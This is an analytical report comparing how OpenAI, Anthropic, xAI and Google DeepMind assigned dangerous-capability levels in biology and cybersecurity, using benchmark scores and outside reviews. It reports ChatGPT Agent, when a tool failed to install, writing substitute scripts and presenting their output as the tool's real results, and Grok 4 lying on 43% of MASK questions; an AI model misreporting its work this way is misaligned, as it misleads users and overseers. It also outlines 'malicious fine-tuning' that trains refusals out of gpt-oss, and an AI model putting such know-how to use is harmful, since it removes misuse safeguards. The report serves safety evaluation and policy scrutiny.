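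Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours probing Agent for dangerous help. It gave more accurate citations than earlier models did, which made obscure publications easier to find, and it could handle several parts of a complex request at once. But when it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. SecureBio had seen the same type of failure in o3.

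SecureBio concluded that working across many sources gave Agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's "incremental improvement", and it would have been a better reason to treat Agent differently from o3. The reason would still have been incomplete, because OpenAI's deep research tool had been searching and combining many sources since February without a High label.

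OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version of Agent for three to five hours each. They rated its average success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Agent answered questions at close to a specialist's level but was weaker at carrying out tasks, partly because of technical glitches. OpenAI gave no corresponding score for o3.

The experts thought Agent would be especially useful to people who already have laboratory experience, such as graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of Agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The experts were therefore most confident about people somewhat more experienced than the novices covered by the High threshold, though they also warned about novices with resources who were willing to persist.

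In another exercise, people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. On abrin, a toxin, they averaged 44.7% without Agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. These results seem to be only weak evidence against the label, because the quizzes were designed to detect only a large effect and participants used a pre-release version of Agent with its safeguards on. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants used Claude without safeguards, much as someone who stole the model would.

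### GPT-5 and "organizational readiness"

Three weeks after Agent, OpenAI applied the same label to the reasoning model in GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again said that the company lacked definitive evidence, and that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability. OpenAI had used nearly the same words in April to describe models it did not label.

OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might be more capable. Its argument for Agent had instead relied on gains that had already happened. The reason it gave for GPT-5 would apply even if GPT-5 were slightly weaker than o3, provided that OpenAI expected a stronger update soon.

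Readiness is a sensible reason to run safeguards early. GPT-5 was the first model treated as High in biology that OpenAI offered to outside developers through its API, where it is harder to tell who is asking a question. It is useful to find faults in the safeguards there before a more dangerous model arrives. OpenAI was also right to expect stronger models. Biology scores on SecureBio's public dashboard of test results, launched in 2026, are still rising. But nearly every model has a stronger successor on the way, so readers learn little about a particular model from a label that a company applied for readiness.

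SecureBio compared GPT-5 with o3 more thoroughly than it had been able to compare Agent with o3. It ran each test ten times. The table gives the average score in per cent, followed by ± the standard deviation, which measures how much the ten runs differed.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4 ± 1.7 | 42.0 ± 0.9 | 37.7 ± 1.9 | Not given | 22.6 |
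| Virology, text only | 46.0 ± 1.8 | 44.8 ± 3.3 | 40.6 ± 2.5 | 40.4 ± 2.9 | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7 ± 3.2 | 58.3 ± 2.1 | 42.9 ± 2.6 | 46.0 ± 2.2 | 30.8 |
| Molecular biology | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.2 ± 2.1 | 48.2 ± 1.9 | 41.1 ± 1.3 | 32.4 |
| World-class biology | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 44.1 ± 3.3 | 46.6 ± 2.6 | 47.3 ± 3.1 | Not given |

The release version of o3 did better than GPT-5 on three of SecureBio's five tests and worse on two. SecureBio also tested xAI's Grok 4, which beat both on molecular biology. OpenAI's own tests were just as close. GPT-5 scored highest on TroubleshootingBench, a new set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, but beat o3 by only one percentage point, or one or two questions. On the tacit knowledge test, o3 still had the highest score of any model.

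### What the error ranges allow

On human pathogens, o3's average score is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5's, and o3 would very probably lead again if SecureBio repeated the test. Each average comes from ten runs, and the standard error of the gap between them is √(3.2² + 2.1²)/√10, or about 1.2 points. The ± ranges overlap, with GPT-5's reaching up to 56.9% and o3's reaching down to 56.2%, but they describe single runs, which vary more than ten-run averages.

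GPT-5 leads by 3.5 points on world-class biology, where the same calculation gives an error of about 1.4 points, so this lead is probably not due to chance either. The gaps on the main virology test (0.6 points) and on molecular biology (1.2 points) could easily be chance.

All of this assumes the same questions, and the scores could move further with different ones. On a test of 100 questions where models get about half right, the random choice of questions shifts a score by around five points, although part of the shift cancels out when both models answer the same set. OpenAI similarly warns that the 95% confidence intervals for its own tests can be too narrow when a test is small, because they reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same problem but not all of the variation between problems.

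Whether the model is the release or helpful-only version matters even more. On molecular biology, o3 was slightly ahead in the release versions, but GPT-5 was 7.1 points ahead in the helpful-only versions. On world-class biology, GPT-5 was ahead in the release versions and o3 was ahead in the helpful-only versions. On human pathogens, the helpful-only versions scored lower than the release versions, by 10.8 points for GPT-5 and 12.3 for o3. Both drops are larger than any gap between GPT-5 and o3 in the table.

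That is odd, because a helpful-only model is supposed to reveal ability that refusals hide. The release versions rarely refused in these tests, so there was little to reveal, and the extra training may have lowered accuracy somewhat. OpenAI does not explain the drop. In other cases, refusals can affect scores a great deal. SecureBio reported in 2026 that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused large parts of the pathogen and molecular biology tests, so it had to correct their scores.

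One fair way to compare the models' capabilities is to use the better version of each. GPT-5 then leads by 1.2 points on text-only virology and 0.3 on world-class biology, while o3 leads by 0.6 on virology with images, 1.0 on molecular biology and 4.6 on human pathogens. These results don't suggest that GPT-5 had crossed a threshold that o3 had not. They are compatible with both models being below the threshold or both being above it. Both scored far higher than the human experts, but nobody has established what score would show that a model can meaningfully help a novice.

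### What these tests miss

In the system cards that Ho and Berg reviewed, about half of OpenAI's biological evaluations were automatically graded question sets, which have the same limits as Anthropic's written tests.

If a model can look up the answer to a test question by browsing, its score overstates how well it can reason, so OpenAI blocked or removed such cases and sometimes reported only results without browsing. Further cleaning of this kind lowered an o3 score of 43% on the protocol test. This approach is right for measuring reasoning, but an attacker would use browsing. A test that excludes it would miss the one thing SecureBio thought Agent did clearly better than o3, which was finding scattered information.

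Longer tasks are another gap, which SecureBio partly filled for GPT-5 by giving the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 several multi-step tasks. The two models scored almost the same on a long virology design task (0.825 for GPT-5 and 0.830 for o3). GPT-5 did better at designing DNA fragments that also had to get past suppliers' screening (0.579 against 0.493). It scored lower than o3 at programming a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22), but o3's results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much.

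All of these tasks are much shorter than a real attempt. In its own analysis of how an attack would unfold, OpenAI assumes that someone would have to use the model for weeks or months. In that time, a person could try things in a laboratory, report what went wrong and ask again. OpenAI later used GPT-5 in this way to improve a standard method for copying DNA. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported in December, four months after the label, that the method became 79 times as efficient over several rounds of real laboratory work. OpenAI did not run the same experiment with o3, so the result is no evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous. It does suggest that both models may have been more useful in a laboratory than written tests could show.

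### Praise for the label and doubts about o3

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, welcomed OpenAI's decision on Agent. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its technical consultant Teran praised OpenAI for designating Agent High without definitive evidence and called such precaution essential for new technologies. Teran also approved of the detailed system card and the outside testing. The open questions were practical, such as how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect misuse.

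Teran judged the decision and the safeguards but did not compare Agent with earlier models. The April decision looks worse by the same standard, because OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence then and thought its models were close to the threshold, but did not declare High.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* agrees that Agent might have dangerous abilities in biology, but argues that OpenAI had not ruled them out for its earlier models either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on virology questions matched to their specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought that o3 gave novices no meaningful help. A high score on written questions does not settle whether o3 could meaningfully help novices, but the complaint about the missing explanation is valid, and the similar scores of o3 and GPT-5 strengthen it.

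According to AI Lab Watch, the main change in July was that OpenAI argued for the first time, with Agent, that a system was safe because of its safeguards, which became "load-bearing". Until then, it had argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. A follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes the same shift at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's protections against misuse moderately robust, but doubted that banning users would achieve much, because they could open new accounts. It also could not tell whether OpenAI believed it had met its own High standard for security, which the system card covers in one paragraph.

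The safeguards changed how the models behaved. OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5, without their outer layers of filters, on difficult prompts that biology PhDs had written to extract dangerous help. GPT-5 responded safely 92.1% of the time and o3 82.9%. In side-by-side comparisons, testers judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of cases, and in a separate exercise o3 often disclosed slightly more information. o3, which did not have the High label, was somewhat easier to misuse, although the two models had similar knowledge of biology.

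## The open-weight gpt-oss models, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single high-end graphics processor and comes close to o4-mini in general ability. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

Neither model received the High label. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model did not reach the company's indicative thresholds in any of the three risk areas. OpenAI then trained one version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High.

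Much of the case rests on a comparison with o3. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the dangerous versions did worse than o3, which it describes as below High in both areas. OpenAI made this comparison in the same week that it labelled GPT-5 High, though GPT-5 scored about the same as o3 in biology.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

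A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and fix faults later. It loses these options once other people have the weights. The paper *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that open-weight models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly".

The released gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Someone with the weights can train the refusals away, so testing only the released version would be misleading.

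Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this themselves and called the method malicious fine-tuning. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. For the biology version, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. They put extra effort into training it to correct laboratory protocols, where early experiments had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts. For training data, they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet.

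The imagined attacker has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, but the choice is still sensible because one skilled group could do the training and pass the resulting model on to novices.

The study probably somewhat underestimates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not try adding back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

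### The biology results

The main comparison models were o3, with its refusals removed and browsing switched on, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives percentage scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, original | gpt-oss-120b, maliciously fine-tuned | o3 | Best of the other open models | Human experts |
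|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | About 20 |
| Correcting published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 42 (median) |
| Correcting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

On the fourth test, which measured tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned model and o3 scored about a point apart. Wallace and colleagues reported gpt-oss ahead, but o3 is ahead in the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss.

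The evidence that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 therefore comes mostly from the two protocol tests. The 11-point gap on ProtocolQA is about 12 of its 108 questions and probably reflects a real difference. The 6.5-point gap on TroubleshootingBench is only three or four of the 52 questions used, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The gap was smaller on SecureBio's tests, where, on average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with browsing. SecureBio also gave gpt-oss longer tasks and probed it by hand, and OpenAI's summary of the overall finding is that gpt-oss was below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". The paper's abstract mentions only that gpt-oss underperforms o3, which is too simple given their similar average performance on SecureBio's tests.

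The comparison with o3 favoured gpt-oss, since o3 did not get the extra biology training. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss was weaker. But it also means that OpenAI compared the estimated worst case for gpt-oss with something less than the worst case for o3.

The cybersecurity results were further from the threshold. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

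OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near its level. OpenAI initially compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study and strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so those models' worst-case capabilities may be higher than their scores suggest.

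This is a good argument that the release would do little additional harm, but it is irrelevant to whether gpt-oss was High. OpenAI's definition compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021, so a model could be High even if several equally capable ones were already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases, each adding little, could eventually reach High or even Critical. OpenAI had made the same argument about small steps when it labelled ChatGPT Agent in July.

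### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and created TroubleshootingBench.

METR (2025) published its own account of the review. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it reports that this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result.

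METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because, by its count, this was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The test therefore seemed especially important in deciding whether a model would be designated High. An early version had also overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

One recommendation to OpenAI was to leave ProtocolQA out of its thresholds, because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, replying that the test provided a unique signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have been above METR's expert baselines on every remaining test of the original four, so a finding of "below o3" would have been much less reassuring.

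OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six most urgent recommendations, in METR's judgment. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High, such as the expert baselines a model must exceed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and "available safeguards". When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

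The mention of safeguards is puzzling because OpenAI's framework defines High by what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues use the same phrase when discussing the risk of the whole release, where safeguards clearly matter. OpenAI's answer to METR may have been about that broader risk. If safeguards do affect the label, two equally capable models could receive different labels.

### Why GPT-5 was High and gpt-oss was not

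| | gpt-oss-120b, maliciously fine-tuned | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's written tests | Similar to o3 on average | Similar to o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 6.5 points below o3 | 1 point above o3 |
| Expert baselines on both protocol tests | Missed | Missed |
| OpenAI's reason for the designation | The model did not reach High | Precaution and readiness, without definitive evidence |
| Filters and bans after release | OpenAI cannot impose them | OpenAI runs them |

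GPT-5 was probably somewhat more capable than gpt-oss. It was better at correcting protocols and could read images. gpt-oss handles only text, and OpenAI thought this would limit its use in a laboratory. These differences could justify different labels if the threshold lay between the two models, but OpenAI did not claim that it did. OpenAI also had not labelled o3, which was about as capable as GPT-5.

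The larger difference was in how much evidence OpenAI required. It labelled GPT-5 High without proof that the model was dangerous, even though GPT-5 missed the expert baselines for correcting protocols. When gpt-oss missed the same baselines, OpenAI cited this as a sign that the model was below High and did not apply the label.

OpenAI labelled GPT-5 partly because it wanted its safeguards ready for future updates. That reason would make little sense for gpt-oss, because OpenAI cannot update copies that other people have downloaded and has no filters around those copies to practise with. But the general case for caution applies more strongly to gpt-oss, because OpenAI cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

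A High designation would also have had very different consequences for gpt-oss than for GPT-5. GPT-5 could use safeguards that OpenAI had already built for ChatGPT Agent. An open-weight model designated High would need sufficient safeguards before release too, but OpenAI had just shown that it could remove gpt-oss's refusals through further training.

A developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. Stricter filtering may work better. The newsletter article *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which much smaller models, trained without texts related to biological risk, scored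 close to chance on tests of the subject.

A High label would therefore very probably have stopped the release. OpenAI could have tried to use its framework's exception for when a rival releases an unprotected model. But it would have had to treat the rival's model as comparably dangerous and keep its own safeguards stronger, which is hard with a model that anyone can retrain.

### How open weights change the cut-off

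In the earlier formula, the cut-off for declaring a level is U/(U + M), where U is the loss from unneeded safeguards and M is the extra harm from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards.

Suppose that for a model on the company's own servers, U is 1 and M is 19. The cut-off is then 1/20, or 5%. For an open-weight model, the label means giving up the release, so U might be 20. M also rises, perhaps to 60, because the company cannot recall the model. The cut-off is then 20/80, or 25%. A company that saw a 15% chance of danger in each model would label the first and release the second without a label.

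If M rose to 400 instead because the weights can't be recalled, the cut-off would be 20/420, or just under 5%, and the company would label both. Open weights therefore make a label less likely only if they increase the loss from cancelling the release by a larger factor than they increase the harm from a mistake.

A company could make this calculation in good faith when deciding whether to publish a model. But if it also used the calculation to choose the label, readers would take "not High" as a statement about the model's ability when the label partly reflected how much the company wanted to release the model.

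### Was the label chosen to allow the release?

A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI placed the High threshold just above gpt-oss. OpenAI decides where the threshold lies and has not published its criteria, so an outsider could not tell. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected its upcoming models to get the High label soon. The comparison with o3 also worked only because OpenAI had left o3's April designation unchanged. If it had treated o3 as High once it gave ChatGPT Agent that label, being weaker than o3 would no longer have meant being weaker than a model below High.

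In OpenAI's defence, it tested gpt-oss much harder than it needed to if it only wanted a low score. It trained the model to be dangerous, gave outside reviewers non-public details of the training data, and published results that were sometimes level with o3's. It could have reported mainly refusal rates for unsafe requests, as other developers had often done for their recent open-weight releases. Extra testing of this kind is right for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after release.

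This defence is fairly convincing about the measurements but less so about the threshold. OpenAI could have measured the model's ability honestly and still applied a more lenient rule than it did for GPT-5.

The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal thresholds and the date it set them. If OpenAI set them before seeing the gpt-oss results and applied the same ones to GPT-5, the suspicion would be much weaker. If the thresholds changed during the study, or if gpt-oss crossed them and OpenAI made an exception, the suspicion would look much stronger.

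An early draft of the paper might also help. METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published version when discussing the criteria for High, but OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the differences were innocent, though they may well have been.

The Safety Advisory Group's records could show whether it discussed how a High designation would affect the release of gpt-oss, and whether it would have given a closed model with the same scores the same label. A trial of novices using the fine-tuned gpt-oss could show whether the label was correct, but not why OpenAI chose it.

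Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. If OpenAI later held back an open-weight model because it scored about as well as GPT-5, that would be good evidence that the label can stop a release the company wants to make.

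## Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think under their own companies' rules

Two other developers released strong models in the summer of 2025 under policies that work differently from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July without assigning it a capability level. On 1 August, Google DeepMind published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but that it could not yet tell whether the model had the dangerous ability itself.

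### Grok 4's biology scores

SecureBio tested Grok 4 alongside GPT-5 and o3, and OpenAI published the results in the GPT-5 system card. The table shows Grok 4's average percentage score over ten runs, the standard deviation, and how many percentage points it scored above or below the release versions of GPT-5 and o3.

| Test | Grok 4 | Against GPT-5 | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 45.8 ± 2.8 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
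| Human pathogens | 51.4 ± 2.2 | −2.3 | −6.9 |
| Molecular biology | 51.7 ± 1.7 | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| World-class biology | 37.4 ± 4.1 | −10.2 | −6.7 |

Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on virology and beat both on molecular biology by more than chance would explain. It was clearly behind both on world-class biology and behind o3 on human pathogens. It also scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on human pathogens, but that difference could be due to chance.

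OpenAI gives only one set of scores for Grok 4, with none for a helpful-only version, and how Grok 4 compares with GPT-5 depends on which version of GPT-5 is used. Against the helpful-only GPT-5, Grok 4 leads on three of the four tests, by 3.5 to 8.5 points, and trails on world-class biology. Comparing release versions is fairer, but a helpful-only Grok 4 might have scored higher or lower.

xAI's own virology scores are much higher. With safeguards removed, it measured 60% on the text-only questions for the version it sells to developers and 71% for the consumer version. xAI does not explain how it ran the test. It may have used the easier single-answer format, in which o3 also scored much higher. xAI also compares its scores with an expert average of 22.1%, which comes from the full test, including questions with images.

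### What xAI measures instead of a level

Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publicly disclosing any safety testing, and had not answered questions about whether a system card existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being transparent about its risk assessments. The model's page in Microsoft's cloud catalogue, *Grok 4*, lists a release date of 9 July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

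xAI also published its rules late. In a February draft, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months and expected the framework to apply only to models "not currently in development". The finished *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025) has the same August date as the model card, so people had been using Grok 4 for six weeks before xAI published the framework.

xAI declares no capability levels in either document. This was unusual, at least by earlier standards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists xAI among twelve companies with published policies, and recalls that every policy METR studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds.

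xAI instead measures how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model has worrying tendencies such as lying, and how much it can do that would be useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes. xAI (2025) kept these three groups in the framework it published that December. In August it set numerical limits for releasing a model only in the first two groups:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with SecureBio.
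- The model must lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

Grok 4 met the second limit with a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic misalignment the limit is supposed to address.

It is unclear whether Grok 4 met the biology limit. xAI reports that the model answered practically none of a large set of harmful requests, and at most 1% when testers added jailbreaks, but those requests covered serious crime in general. A note added to the LessWrong version of the same critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI never said whether it had met the limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions.

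The low answer rates also depend on instructions against misuse in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. According to the same post, xAI apparently added these instructions in late August. If so, Grok 4 ran without them for about its first six weeks. In Microsoft's tests, Grok 4 scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than the other models Microsoft offered in the same way, though Microsoft may have tested it with different instructions.

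An answer rate measures safeguards, so a very capable model would pass xAI's test if it refused nearly all restricted questions, while a weak model that answered them all would fail. The limit is also less strict than it may sound. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions would pass, but if each attempt is independent, someone who tries 25 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, however, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

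### Why a missing label is not a low label

xAI did not think Grok 4 was weak in biology. It called the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" its area of highest concern, and responded by putting filters against biological weapons on all its products. It added similar filters for chemical weapons. xAI also stated that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state. These are roughly the two kinds of protection that make up ASL-3, although xAI published too little about either for an outsider to judge whether they were as strong.

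xAI nevertheless judged the overall risk from Grok 4 to be "low", both for misuse and for humans losing control of the model. This is easy to mistake for a low capability level. xAI was describing the risk that remained with its safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a model could do without them. The same model could be High in OpenAI's sense and low-risk in xAI's. xAI makes a related point about its own biology scores, which it says show a greater ability to enable weapons development but "not necessarily increased risk".

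Grok 4 also differs from o3, although neither model had a label. OpenAI compared o3 with a threshold and decided that it was below. xAI had no capability threshold to compare Grok 4 with, so the lack of a label does not mean that the model was below one. Under Anthropic's rules, xAI would have had to show that Grok 4 was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger safeguards. That would probably have been difficult, because xAI itself described the model as significantly better than human experts.

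### What Google DeepMind's alert means

Google DeepMind has capability thresholds called critical capability levels. The February version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which applied to Deep Think, defines the level for CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with few resources carry out scientific protocols, and thereby substantially increase that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. This increase is measured against someone who does not use generative AI.

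Google DeepMind sets the alert threshold below the critical level to flag models that may reach that level before the next round of testing. If the critical level were 70 on a made-up scale and models gained up to 10 points between rounds, the alert threshold would need to be 60. Models at 63 and 75 would both trigger the alert, but only the one at 75 would have the dangerous ability. Experts then have to work out whether a model that triggers the alert has the ability.

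Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports alerts in two areas, cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. In cybersecurity, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think had met an alert threshold but not the critical level, because it still struggled with the hardest challenges. For CBRN weapons, the company said it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* blurred the difference between these findings by reporting that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas".

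### The evidence on Deep Think

The CBRN alert was based mainly on expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts probed the model on selected attack scenarios, looking at everything a poorly resourced attacker would need. They estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought the model provided substantial uplift over web searches in some stages of an attack.

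Google DeepMind did not publish the estimates, and it withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. It also did not say what score triggers the CBRN alert. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Deep Think barely reached the alert threshold or far exceeded it.

The other evidence was mixed:

- On multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model. Google DeepMind treats these as rule-out tests, so the high scores did not settle the question.
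- On open-ended questions, which experts graded by hand, its answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. They did not consistently get a user through all the difficult steps.
- Outside testers reported in interim results that the model gave specific and sometimes usable technical help, but also made occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors matter a great deal here, because the critical level concerns people who lack that expertise.

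The virology questions came from an earlier version of SecureBio's test, in which the model picks a single answer, so Deep Think's score cannot be compared with SecureBio's results for Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3.

Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it treated the model much as if it had. It prepared a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal council reviewed the case before launch. The framework requires that step only for models that have reached a critical level. Google DeepMind also limited how fast people could use the model, blocked dangerous answers, and had specialists review suspicious conversations. Its security for the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level.

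### How the alert ended

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) said that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL [critical capability level] was not met" for Deep Think. Google DeepMind gave no details of the analysis with this statement, but it settled the question it had left open in August. Anthropic had not settled the equivalent question for Opus 4 by September.

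Google DeepMind had also changed the definition in the meantime. The company wrote that its September revision "sharpened" the critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new CBRN level requires help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" in particular scenarios. It is not clear whether the company cleared Deep Think under the old definition or the new one.

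Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under the revised framework. Yet it did better than Deep Think on a public set of laboratory questions, and its virology score showed no statistically significant change. Experts who probed it found that it mostly saved time and added little to what an attacker could find on the web, which is some evidence that it was not very dangerous. But Google DeepMind described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, so the revision may account for some of the difference between the two models' results. To separate the effect of the new rules from that of the models themselves, the company would have to publish results for both models under the same rules.

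Google DeepMind kept mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the alert had ended. Someone who looked only at the alerts might wrongly conclude that the company had relaxed its protections.

The November report also uses the phrase "cannot rule out being at the CCL" for models whose status Google DeepMind cannot settle. The company applies safeguards to such models, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy. Google DeepMind's wording is clumsy, but it makes the uncertainty clear, which the label ASL-3 alone does not.

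Alerts from different years may not mean the same thing. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This version also adds "tracked" levels for CBRN weapons and some other risks, which capture significant harm at a lower level of ability. The company's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk separately for the tracked and critical levels. As of July 2026, no Google model had reached the critical level, according to Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president quoted in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

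### Similar evidence under different labels

| Model | Status in biology, August 2025 | What the developer had concluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | No definitive evidence that it crossed the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Could not rule out that it crossed the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert | Could not rule out that it reached the critical level |
| o3 | Below High | Close to the threshold, but below it |
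| Grok 4 | No level | No capability threshold to compare it with |

GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 scored within 1.2 points of one another on text-only virology, but each has a different entry in the table. Grok 4 scored well below the other two on world-class biology, but that cannot explain why it had no level, because xAI would not have given it one at any score.

Deep Think has no comparable score, but the experts' assessment of it was similar to the Deloitte specialists' assessment of Opus 4. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic could rule out the dangerous ability, and both added safeguards, although Google DeepMind's term "alert" sounds much milder than Anthropic's "ASL-3".

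## Cybersecurity designations and Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

OpenAI's framework has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity level. In February 2026, OpenAI rated a model High in cybersecurity for the first time, after fairly modest gains over the previous model. Two months later, Anthropic withheld a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public without changing any level.

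### GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI called its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but put it below High. It said the same of the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI then designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do either but could not rule it out, so it designated the model High as a precaution.

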